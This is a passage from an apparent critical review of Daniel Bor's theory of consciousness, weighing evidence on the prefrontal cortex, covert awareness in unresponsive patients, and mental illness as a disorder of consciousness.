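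Damage further back often removes a specific kind of experience, such as colour, while frontal damage rarely does. Similarly, electrically stimulating the back of the brain can produce flashes of light or distort faces, whereas stimulating most of the frontal cortex does not change what the patient experiences. Boly and colleagues also cite sleep studies in which researchers woke people and asked whether they had been dreaming. Activity in a "hot zone" at the back of the brain during non-REM sleep predicted their answers with 85% accuracy.

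Tononi and Koch co-wrote the paper, and Tononi's theory places consciousness mainly at the back of the brain, so they aren't neutral. In a companion article, Odegaard, Knight and Lau replied that the case against the prefrontal cortex relies on insensitive methods. In their view, the prefrontal cortex matters more for the subjective experience of seeing than for the ability to perform visual tasks. Touring a hospital would reveal little about patients' subjective experience.

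Bor and Seth had cited a patient with damage to both sides of the prefrontal cortex who was awake but almost completely unresponsive. This is weak evidence, because some patients who recover from a similar state after damage to the middle of the frontal lobes say they were conscious all along but had no motivation to respond. Patient A is much harder to explain away. Bor could say that other regions had taken over, and he and Seth mention how well the prefrontal cortex compensates for damage, but that defence works best when one side is intact. A person can evidently be conscious without most of the prefrontal cortex.

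The disagreement is narrower than "front versus back" suggests. Boly and colleagues count the parietal lobe as part of the back, so half of Bor's network is in the region they favor. They also accept that attention and working memory affect what people become conscious of, but they treat these as background conditions, whereas Bor treats them as components of consciousness. Either side could accept the finding of Liu, Bayle and colleagues (2023), in *Fronto-parietal networks shape human conscious report through attention gain and reorienting*, that these networks influence what people report seeing by strengthening and redirecting attention.

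### Bor's failed replication

In 2010 Rounis and colleagues reported some of the best causal evidence for the prefrontal cortex's role in consciousness. They used rapid magnetic pulses to suppress activity in the dorsolateral prefrontal cortex for several minutes. People could still identify shapes, but their reports of how clearly they had seen them matched their accuracy less well. Psychologists call this match metacognition, or awareness of one's own perception.

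Bor and colleagues tried to repeat the result in 2017. They assigned 90 volunteers to groups that received pulses over the prefrontal cortex, the parietal cortex, both regions on one side, or the top of the head as a control. Before and after the pulses, volunteers judged whether a diamond was on the left or the right and said whether they were guessing or had some confidence. The program adjusted the contrast to keep them about 75% correct. Among the 53 people left after exclusions, the pulses had no detectable effect on metacognition in any group. In a second experiment, 17 of 27 people gave usable results. Prefrontal stimulation clearly worsened metacognition in three of them and improved it in four, but the three who got worse also changed after control stimulation.

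Most of the excluded volunteers had almost always or almost never given one kind of answer. The standard measure of metacognition then becomes unreliable, because a tiny change in someone's answers can change the score greatly. By the same rule, Rounis and colleagues would have had to exclude 13 of their 20 participants. When Bor and colleagues restored the unreliable scores, they found a significant effect, but it came more from an unexpected improvement in the control group than from a decline in the prefrontal group.

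In *On a ‘failed’ attempt to manipulate visual metacognition with transcranial magnetic stimulation* (2018), Ruby, Maniscalco and Peters objected to the exclusions. Maniscalco had worked on the original study. The three simulated 1,000 experiments in which the effect was real and 1,000 in which it wasn't, and found that exclusions raised the false positive rate only from 4.6% to 4.8%. An effect appeared at first and vanished after exclusions, as Bor's had, in 8.9% of experiments with a real effect and 2.9% of those without one. For someone who initially thought the effect was as likely to be real as not, the probability that it was real would therefore be 8.9 / (8.9 + 2.9), or about 75%.

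In *Response to Ruby et al*, Bor, Barrett and colleagues (2018) say that they excluded people because their scores no longer measured metacognition, whatever the rate of false positives. They also point out that the simulations used data from the original study instead of their own. Their strongest point is that two other ways of calculating the score gave no significant effect even with everyone included. A real effect should not depend so heavily on how the score is calculated. The 75% figure also leaves out the second experiment.

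However, the null result is weak too. By Ruby and colleagues' estimates, Bor's two experiments had a 41% and a 31% chance of detecting an effect as large as the original one. If so, there was about a 40% chance that both would miss a real effect of that size. Bor and colleagues agree that both laboratories' studies were underpowered, and say they have not ruled out a role for the prefrontal cortex. They recommend a larger study that uses brain scans to aim the coil. *Perceptual metacognition of human faces is causally supported by function of the lateral prefrontal cortex* (2020) used scans in this way and reported a positive result. But Rahnev and colleagues (2016) found that stimulating the prefrontal cortex improved metacognition, so the evidence remains mixed.

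Even a clear impairment would not settle the larger question, because someone might see a diamond vividly and still be bad at judging how reliable that perception was. Vivid experience and accurate judgment would be closely linked only in theories where experience depends on being aware of one's own mental states.

### The Cogitate test

The largest direct comparison of workspace and integrated information theory came from the Cogitate consortium. Supporters of both theories agreed on predictions in advance, and neutral teams ran the experiments. *Adversarial testing of global neuronal workspace and integrated information theories of consciousness* (Ferrante, Gorska-Klimowska and colleagues, 2025) reports results from 256 people, who looked at clearly visible faces, objects, letters and letter-like shapes for 0.5 to 1.5 seconds. The researchers measured brain activity with scanners, magnetic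 recordings and electrodes inside the skulls of patients.

Workspace theorists predicted that the prefrontal cortex would carry information about each picture, with a burst of activity when it appeared and another when it vanished. Researchers could use electrodes there to tell faces from objects with about 70% accuracy, but only for a few tenths of a second. They could not tell which way a face was pointing from these electrodes, although they could from electrodes at the back of the brain, with about 95% accuracy. In the main analysis, none of the 655 prefrontal electrodes showed both bursts.

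Supporters of integrated information theory predicted that activity at the back of the brain would last as long as the picture did, and that there would be sustained synchrony between early and later visual areas. The researchers found lasting activity in 25 of 657 electrodes, but did not find the sustained synchrony.

Bor and Seth assign the specific contents of experience to sensory areas, so Bor never predicted that the prefrontal cortex would hold every detail. The missing information about face direction is therefore less of a problem for him than for workspace theorists. The brief prefrontal response is harder for him to explain, because people presumably went on seeing the picture after the response had faded. If Bor replied that looking at a face is too easy to need much help from the network, he would have to accept that the network isn't essential to every moment of experience.

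*Beyond Cortical Signatures* (October 2026) rejects the idea that the recordings were too insensitive to pick up the second burst, because the same prefrontal sites responded strongly when pictures appeared. Workspace theorists have published their own reading of the data. *Neural correlates of perceptual consciousness from within* (July 2026), a review of recordings from inside the skull, finds the results broadly consistent with placing the correlates of consciousness in sensory areas beyond the first stage. None of this directly tests whether the prefrontal cortex is necessary. *Protocol for testing global neuronal workspace and integrated information theories of consciousness* (2026) proposes to do that in monkeys and mice by manipulating the prefrontal cortex and checking whether conscious contents can still be read from the parietal cortex.

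### A synergistic workspace

Bor has since helped to combine the two theories as a co-author of *A synergistic workspace for human consciousness revealed by Integrated Information Decomposition* (Luppi, Mediano and colleagues, 2024). The paper treats the workspace as the brain's architecture and uses integrated information to measure what happens inside it.

They first had to repair the simple measure. Suppose that two units always match and each copies its own previous state. The pair carries only 1 bit about its past, because the units always match, but each unit alone also carries that bit. Subtracting the parts from the whole gives 1 − (1 + 1) = −1, and negative integration makes no sense. The calculation subtracts the shared bit twice, so the revised measure adds it back once, which gives zero.

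The method also separates redundant information, which either of two sources provides alone, from synergistic information, which only the two together provide. Most of what a person sees with one eye is also visible to the other, but stereoscopic depth requires both. Luppi and colleagues applied this idea to brain scans of 100 resting people, dividing each brain into 454 regions. For every pair of regions, they calculated how well past activity predicted future activity, and how much of that predictive information was redundant and how much was synergistic. Regions dominated by synergy made up the workspace. Within it, they defined "gateways" as regions with synergistic links to many brain networks and "broadcasters" as regions with redundant links to many networks. They used redundancy to identify broadcasters because broadcasting means sending out copies of the same information.

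The gateways were mostly in the default mode network, which is active during rest, remembering and thinking about oneself. The broadcasters were mostly in the executive control network, especially the lateral prefrontal cortex, as Dehaene's theory would suggest. The names go a little beyond the evidence, though, because the measure has no direction and cannot show that information enters through the gateways and leaves through the broadcasters.

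The researchers then compared 15 volunteers before, during and after propofol anaesthesia, and scanned 22 patients with lasting disorders of consciousness after brain injury. In both groups, loss of consciousness was associated with less integrated information between gateway regions, and in the volunteers this information recovered as they woke. The original measure showed no decrease common to both groups. The revised measure still applies only to pairs of regions, while Tononi's theory requires a measure for the whole brain.

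This is good evidence that the two theories can work together, but it gives little support to the network in Bor's book. The regions that lost integration were mainly the precuneus and medial prefrontal cortex, on the inner surfaces of the brain, and the inferior parietal cortex. Integration seemed to rise in the lateral prefrontal cortex, though this result changed with the method of analysis. Luppi and colleagues acknowledge that scanning people at rest may underestimate the executive network, which is most active during tasks. Bor's theory would predict a bigger role for it in people trying to solve a problem, which these participants were not doing.

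## Brain damage and mental illness as disorders of consciousness

In the last two chapters of *The Ravenous Brain*, Bor argues that brain scans can reveal awareness in patients who seem to have lost it, and that mental illness is a form of abnormal awareness. Most specialists now accept the claim about scans, but the claim about mental illness is much more speculative.

### Finding awareness with a scanner

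People in a coma keep their eyes closed and cannot be woken. In the vegetative state, patients open their eyes and go through cycles of sleeping and waking, but do nothing that suggests awareness. Patients in a minimally conscious state show signs of awareness that come and go. Some only follow a moving object with their eyes, while others obey simple commands or say a few intelligible words.

Doctors infer all this from behaviour, so a patient who understands everything but can't move looks just like one who understands nothing. Without sensitive bedside tests, doctors may misdiagnose nearly 40% of cases, according to *Consensus on covert awareness* (Schnakers, Overbeek and colleagues, 2025).

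In 2006 Adrian Owen and colleagues scanned the brain of a young woman who had been in a vegetative state since a road accident five months earlier. They told her to imagine playing tennis for 30 seconds, then to rest, and repeated this several times. In other runs they told her to imagine walking through her home. In healthy volunteers, imagining tennis activates the supplementary motor area, which helps to plan movements, while imagining the walk activates regions involved in recognising and navigating places. The woman's brain activity matched theirs in both tasks. Bor worked on the method, and Queen Mary University of London's *Publications* lists him as a co-author of a 2007 paper on using it with patients who cannot communicate.

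Critics suggested that the word "tennis" might have triggered the activity automatically. Owen and colleagues replied that the brain's automatic response to a word is brief, whereas this activity lasted until they told her to rest. Their reply is convincing, and it shows why imagery is better evidence than the simpler test that the New York Journal of Books review attributes to Bor, in which patients only listen to sounds and sentences. A brain may process some speech without awareness, but it is hard to see how anyone could start and stop imagining tennis on request without being conscious.

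In a later study of 54 patients, five could do the imagery task, including two diagnosed as vegetative. One patient answered yes-or-no questions about his life by using one kind of imagery for "yes" and the other for "no".

The task requires much of what Bor considers central to consciousness. Patients have to understand the instruction, keep it in working memory and pay attention for half a minute at a time. If Bor is right, those who succeed have a fairly rich conscious life. But supporters of rival theories would also call these patients conscious, so the result doesn't favour Bor's theory. Patients who have experiences but too little working memory to follow instructions, if they exist, could help decide between the theories, but they would fail the test. This matters in practice because someone might feel pain without being able to imagine tennis. *The Meaning of Pain in the Clinical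 Management of Patients* (2026) warns that doctors often undertreat pain in people with disorders of consciousness.

### One patient in four

*Cognitive Motor Dissociation in Disorders of Consciousness* (Bodien, Allanson and colleagues, 2024) is the largest study of these hidden responses. It combined results from 353 adults at six centres, who were tested with brain scans, electroencephalography (EEG, which records electrical activity from the scalp) or both. Of the 241 who did not visibly respond to commands, 60 (25%) showed a response in their brain activity. These 60 included 28 of the 140 patients in a coma or vegetative state. Hidden responses were more common in younger patients and in those with traumatic injuries.

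Of the 112 patients who showed evidence of awareness at the bedside by following commands or speaking, only 43 (38%) passed the brain test. The other 69 failed, perhaps because they tired, lost concentration or moved in the scanner.

A positive result is therefore much more informative than a negative one. Suppose that 30% of unresponsive patients can follow commands, and that the test detects 38% of them and wrongly flags 5% of the others. A positive result then raises the probability that a patient can follow commands from 30% to about 77%. A negative result lowers it only to about 22%, so a family can conclude very little from it.

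The 25% figure is uncertain. The rate ranged from 2% to 45% between centres, which used different tasks and recruited patients in different ways. Many patients took part because relatives had heard about the study, according to Harvard Gazette's *international study detects consciousness in unresponsive patients* (2024). Scans and EEG also agreed hardly better than chance. Bodien and colleagues suggest that awareness may fluctuate between tests, or that the two methods measure different things. Some of the positive results may also be wrong.

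In *False-Positive Calls of Reimplemented Published Analyses for Covert Command-Following*, Gorenshtein, Adiniaev and colleagues (2026) examined that possibility for EEG. They rebuilt ten published analysis methods and ran them on recordings from patients who had received no commands. Seven methods wrongly detected command-following in 0% to 6.9% of patients, but the other three did so in 14% to 23%. With a false positive rate of 23%, a positive result in the example above would raise the probability only to about 41%.

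One of the three was a 2011 method that Bodien and colleagues cite among those their centres had tested on healthy people. It treated overlapping measurements as independent, which made chance differences look significant. After Gorenshtein and colleagues corrected this error, the method flagged only 0.8% of a new group of patients but still detected 93% of sessions in which stroke patients were imagining movements. The error doesn't affect the 2006 scans, but some of the patients in the 25% may not have been following commands.

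Clinical practice is still cautious. *Disorders of Consciousness, Language and Communication Following Severe Brain Injury* (2025) explains that American and European guidelines give only weak recommendations for brain tests when repeated bedside examinations are ambiguous. Schnakers and colleagues surveyed 96 specialists, who agreed on "covert awareness" as the best name for the condition. Only 28% of them used tests in which patients are asked to do something.

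### Too much consciousness and too little

Bor begins the chapter on mental illness with the symptoms of his wife, who has bipolar disorder. Graves quotes him as suggesting that her depression might be "not enough consciousness to go around" and her mania "too much consciousness for her brain to cope with". His publisher says he regards all mental illnesses as disorders of consciousness in this broader sense.

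Bor sees autism as an excess of awareness. In his account, autistic people experience so much that the world becomes chaotic, and they seek order in rules, routines and narrow interests, which can also make them highly skilled. He argues that a wider consciousness should produce a more patterned mind. Bor had earlier scanned a man with Asperger syndrome and an extraordinary memory for numbers, whose lateral prefrontal cortex was unusually active as he memorised digits. The man also had synaesthesia and saw numbers as colours and shapes, so the result may reveal little about autism in general.

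According to the New York Journal of Books review, Bor says that children with attention deficit hyperactivity disorder (ADHD) have a weak working memory and an underactive prefrontal-parietal network, and that their restlessness is an attempt to compensate. He says that people with schizophrenia also have a poor working memory and a prefrontal cortex that works badly, but they keep searching for hidden structure in a faulty stream of experience. The patterns they find become delusions and hallucinations.

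Bor's account of schizophrenia is the most persuasive because it follows from his main theory. If people are hungry for patterns and often accept false ones, someone just as hungry but less able to check them should accept many more. This would help explain why delusions are often elaborate theories and not just confusion. Bekinschtein illustrates the idea with *A Beautiful Mind*, the film about the mathematician John Nash, who finds codes in scribbles on his wall. Seeing structure that others miss is useful to a cryptographer, but Nash could not tell real patterns from imaginary ones. Graves thought that combining evolution and neuroscience in this way could benefit psychiatry.

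### Measuring more and less

The theory is only a metaphor unless researchers can measure how much consciousness a patient has. The best example of such a measurement comes from schizophrenia. In *Disruption of Conscious Access in Schizophrenia*, Berkovitch, Dehaene and Gaillard (2017) review experiments in which patients needed a stronger or longer stimulus to see it consciously, although their unconscious processing was normal. They suggest that attention doesn't amplify the signal enough, which fits Bor's emphasis on attention. The higher threshold is a measurable sense in which people with schizophrenia are less conscious of the world.

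There is some evidence for "more" consciousness in autism too. In 2012 Anna Remington and colleagues asked adults to search for a letter while watching for a small shape at the edge of the screen. As the search became harder, most people got worse at detecting the shape, but autistic adults did not. They seemed to have spare perceptual capacity. Evidence from brain connections is less consistent, since Supekar and colleagues (2013) found stronger connections than usual in autistic children, while a larger analysis by Di Martino and colleagues (2014) found mostly weaker ones in autistic males. Stronger connections would also not necessarily mean more consciousness.

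Bor measures consciousness differently from one condition to another. In ADHD, "less" consciousness largely means a weaker working memory. By that standard autistic people should also have less, because Habib and colleagues (2019) pooled the available studies and found that working memory in autism is worse on average. Many people also have a poor working memory during mania, when Bor says they have too much consciousness. He could reply that autism and mania increase the amount of information reaching awareness without increasing the capacity to handle it. This is sensible, but it would mean that "more consciousness" and "less consciousness" are no longer opposites, since the same person could have both.

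Working memory problems are also too common across disorders to explain why people develop one and not another. In 2021, Abramovitch and colleagues reviewed meta-analyses of many psychiatric conditions and found cognitive impairments in nearly all of them. Poor working memory might make people more vulnerable to mental illness in general, or it might result from illness, worry and bad sleep.

Bor's terms also blur the difference between conscious level and conscious content. According to Sanders, a minor stroke left Bor's father with limited awareness of his left side. He was fully awake but had lost part of the content of his consciousness. Depression is harder to describe as a loss of either kind. Someone who lies awake going over the same miserable thought isn't partly anaesthetised, and may be painfully aware of that thought. Their condition is better described as a narrowing in the range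 of their thoughts. Mania seems to involve both faster thoughts and higher arousal, which are also distinct.

This vagueness makes the theory too easy to defend. Bor interprets restlessness in ADHD as compensation for too little consciousness, and routines in autism as a response to too much. If autistic people were restless and children with ADHD loved routine, he could presumably have reversed the explanations. A better version of the theory would state in advance which measure should rise or fall in each disorder, and whether symptoms should improve when that measure returns to normal.

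### Training, meditation and sleep

Bor favours treatments that strengthen working memory, along with meditation and better sleep. He distinguishes serious working memory training from popular brain games, which he says don't work. He thinks drugs for schizophrenia treat the symptoms and not the underlying problem.

Cognitive training has had disappointing results for ADHD. Westwood and colleagues (2023) combined 36 randomised trials of computerised cognitive training, many of which trained working memory. Working memory improved, but the training had no clear effect on overall symptoms and only a small one on inattention when the children were rated by people who probably didn't know who had received it. If weak working memory were the main cause of ADHD, improving it should have helped more.

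Results for schizophrenia are better. Vita and colleagues (2021) analysed 130 trials of cognitive remediation, a broader treatment that often combines exercises with help from a therapist, and found small to moderate improvements in thinking and everyday functioning. Programmes that taught strategies and connected them to daily life worked better. This fits Bor's interest in chunking, although it supports teaching people how to use their memory more than it supports memory exercises alone.

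Dunning and Holmes (2014), in *Does working memory training promote the use of strategies*, reached a similar conclusion about healthy people. Those who practised tasks that became harder as they improved did better on some untrained memory tests and reported grouping items more often. They may have learned to chunk without gaining capacity, much like the runner who remembered 80 digits.

Bor helped to test chunking as a treatment for early Alzheimer's disease in a randomised trial of 30 patients (Huntley, Hampshire and colleagues, 2017, *Adaptive working memory strategy training in early Alzheimer's disease*). Fifteen patients practised remembering sequences with a pattern, such as 2, 4, 6, 8, in 18 half-hour sessions over about eight weeks. The sequences grew longer when they succeeded and shorter when they failed. The other 15 spent the same number of sessions remembering three random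 digits.

| Measure | Chunking group, before and after | Control group, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| Patterned digits remembered | 5.49 → 6.30 | 5.53 → 5.79 |
| Random digits remembered | 5.23 → 5.64 | 5.01 → 5.33 |
| Patterned locations remembered | 3.83 → 3.98 | 3.90 → 4.04 |
| General cognition (out of 30) | 26.00 → 26.10 | 25.93 → 24.60 |
| Story recall | 7.20 → 12.47 | 7.93 → 7.73 |

The chunking group improved more on patterned digits, as expected, but not on random digits, locations or tests of executive control. Huntley and colleagues conclude that the patients had learned to apply a verbal strategy and had not become more intelligent. The improvement in story recall is the most encouraging result, because nobody had trained the patients to remember stories, and linking the events of a story might well involve chunking.

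The difference in general cognition is less impressive. The chunking group barely changed, while the control group lost 1.33 points in about eight weeks, a rapid decline for early Alzheimer's disease. With only 15 people in each group, chance could have contributed. The trial was also not blinded, so the researchers' expectations may have affected some scores. The trial does not show that chunking was responsible either, because the control task was much easier as well as unpatterned. A fairer control task would have used random digits and also become harder as people improved.

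Brain scans showed that activity in the prefrontal-parietal network fell in the chunking group and rose in the controls. This fits Bor's idea that chunks need less conscious effort once people have learned to use them, though the two groups did about equally well on the task in the scanner.

*Adaptive Computerized Working Memory Training in Patients With Mild Cognitive Impairment* reports a larger, double-blind trial of 68 people with mild cognitive impairment, which often precedes dementia. Training that adapted to each person's ability was no better than training that did not. The programme did not specifically teach chunking, so Bor could argue that it left out the useful part. Testing this would take a larger blinded trial comparing the programme directly with one that teaches chunking.

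Goyal and colleagues (2014) reviewed 47 trials of meditation and found that mindfulness programmes slightly reduced anxiety and depression, but found no evidence that they worked better than other active treatments such as exercise. Bor says that meditation improves attention and working memory. But if it does this by increasing consciousness, it isn't obvious why it should also help people who supposedly have too much of it.

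Bor's claim about sleep has better support. According to the University of Sussex, he suggested that disrupted sleep is likely to be a cause of some conditions and not just a symptom. Freeman and colleagues (2017) tested this with 3,755 students who had insomnia, half of whom were given an online course of therapy for it. The course improved their sleep and slightly reduced paranoia and hallucinations. Many students dropped out, and most were not psychiatric patients, but the trial is good evidence that poor sleep contributes to such experiences. It does not show whether mental illness has anything to do with the amount of consciousness.
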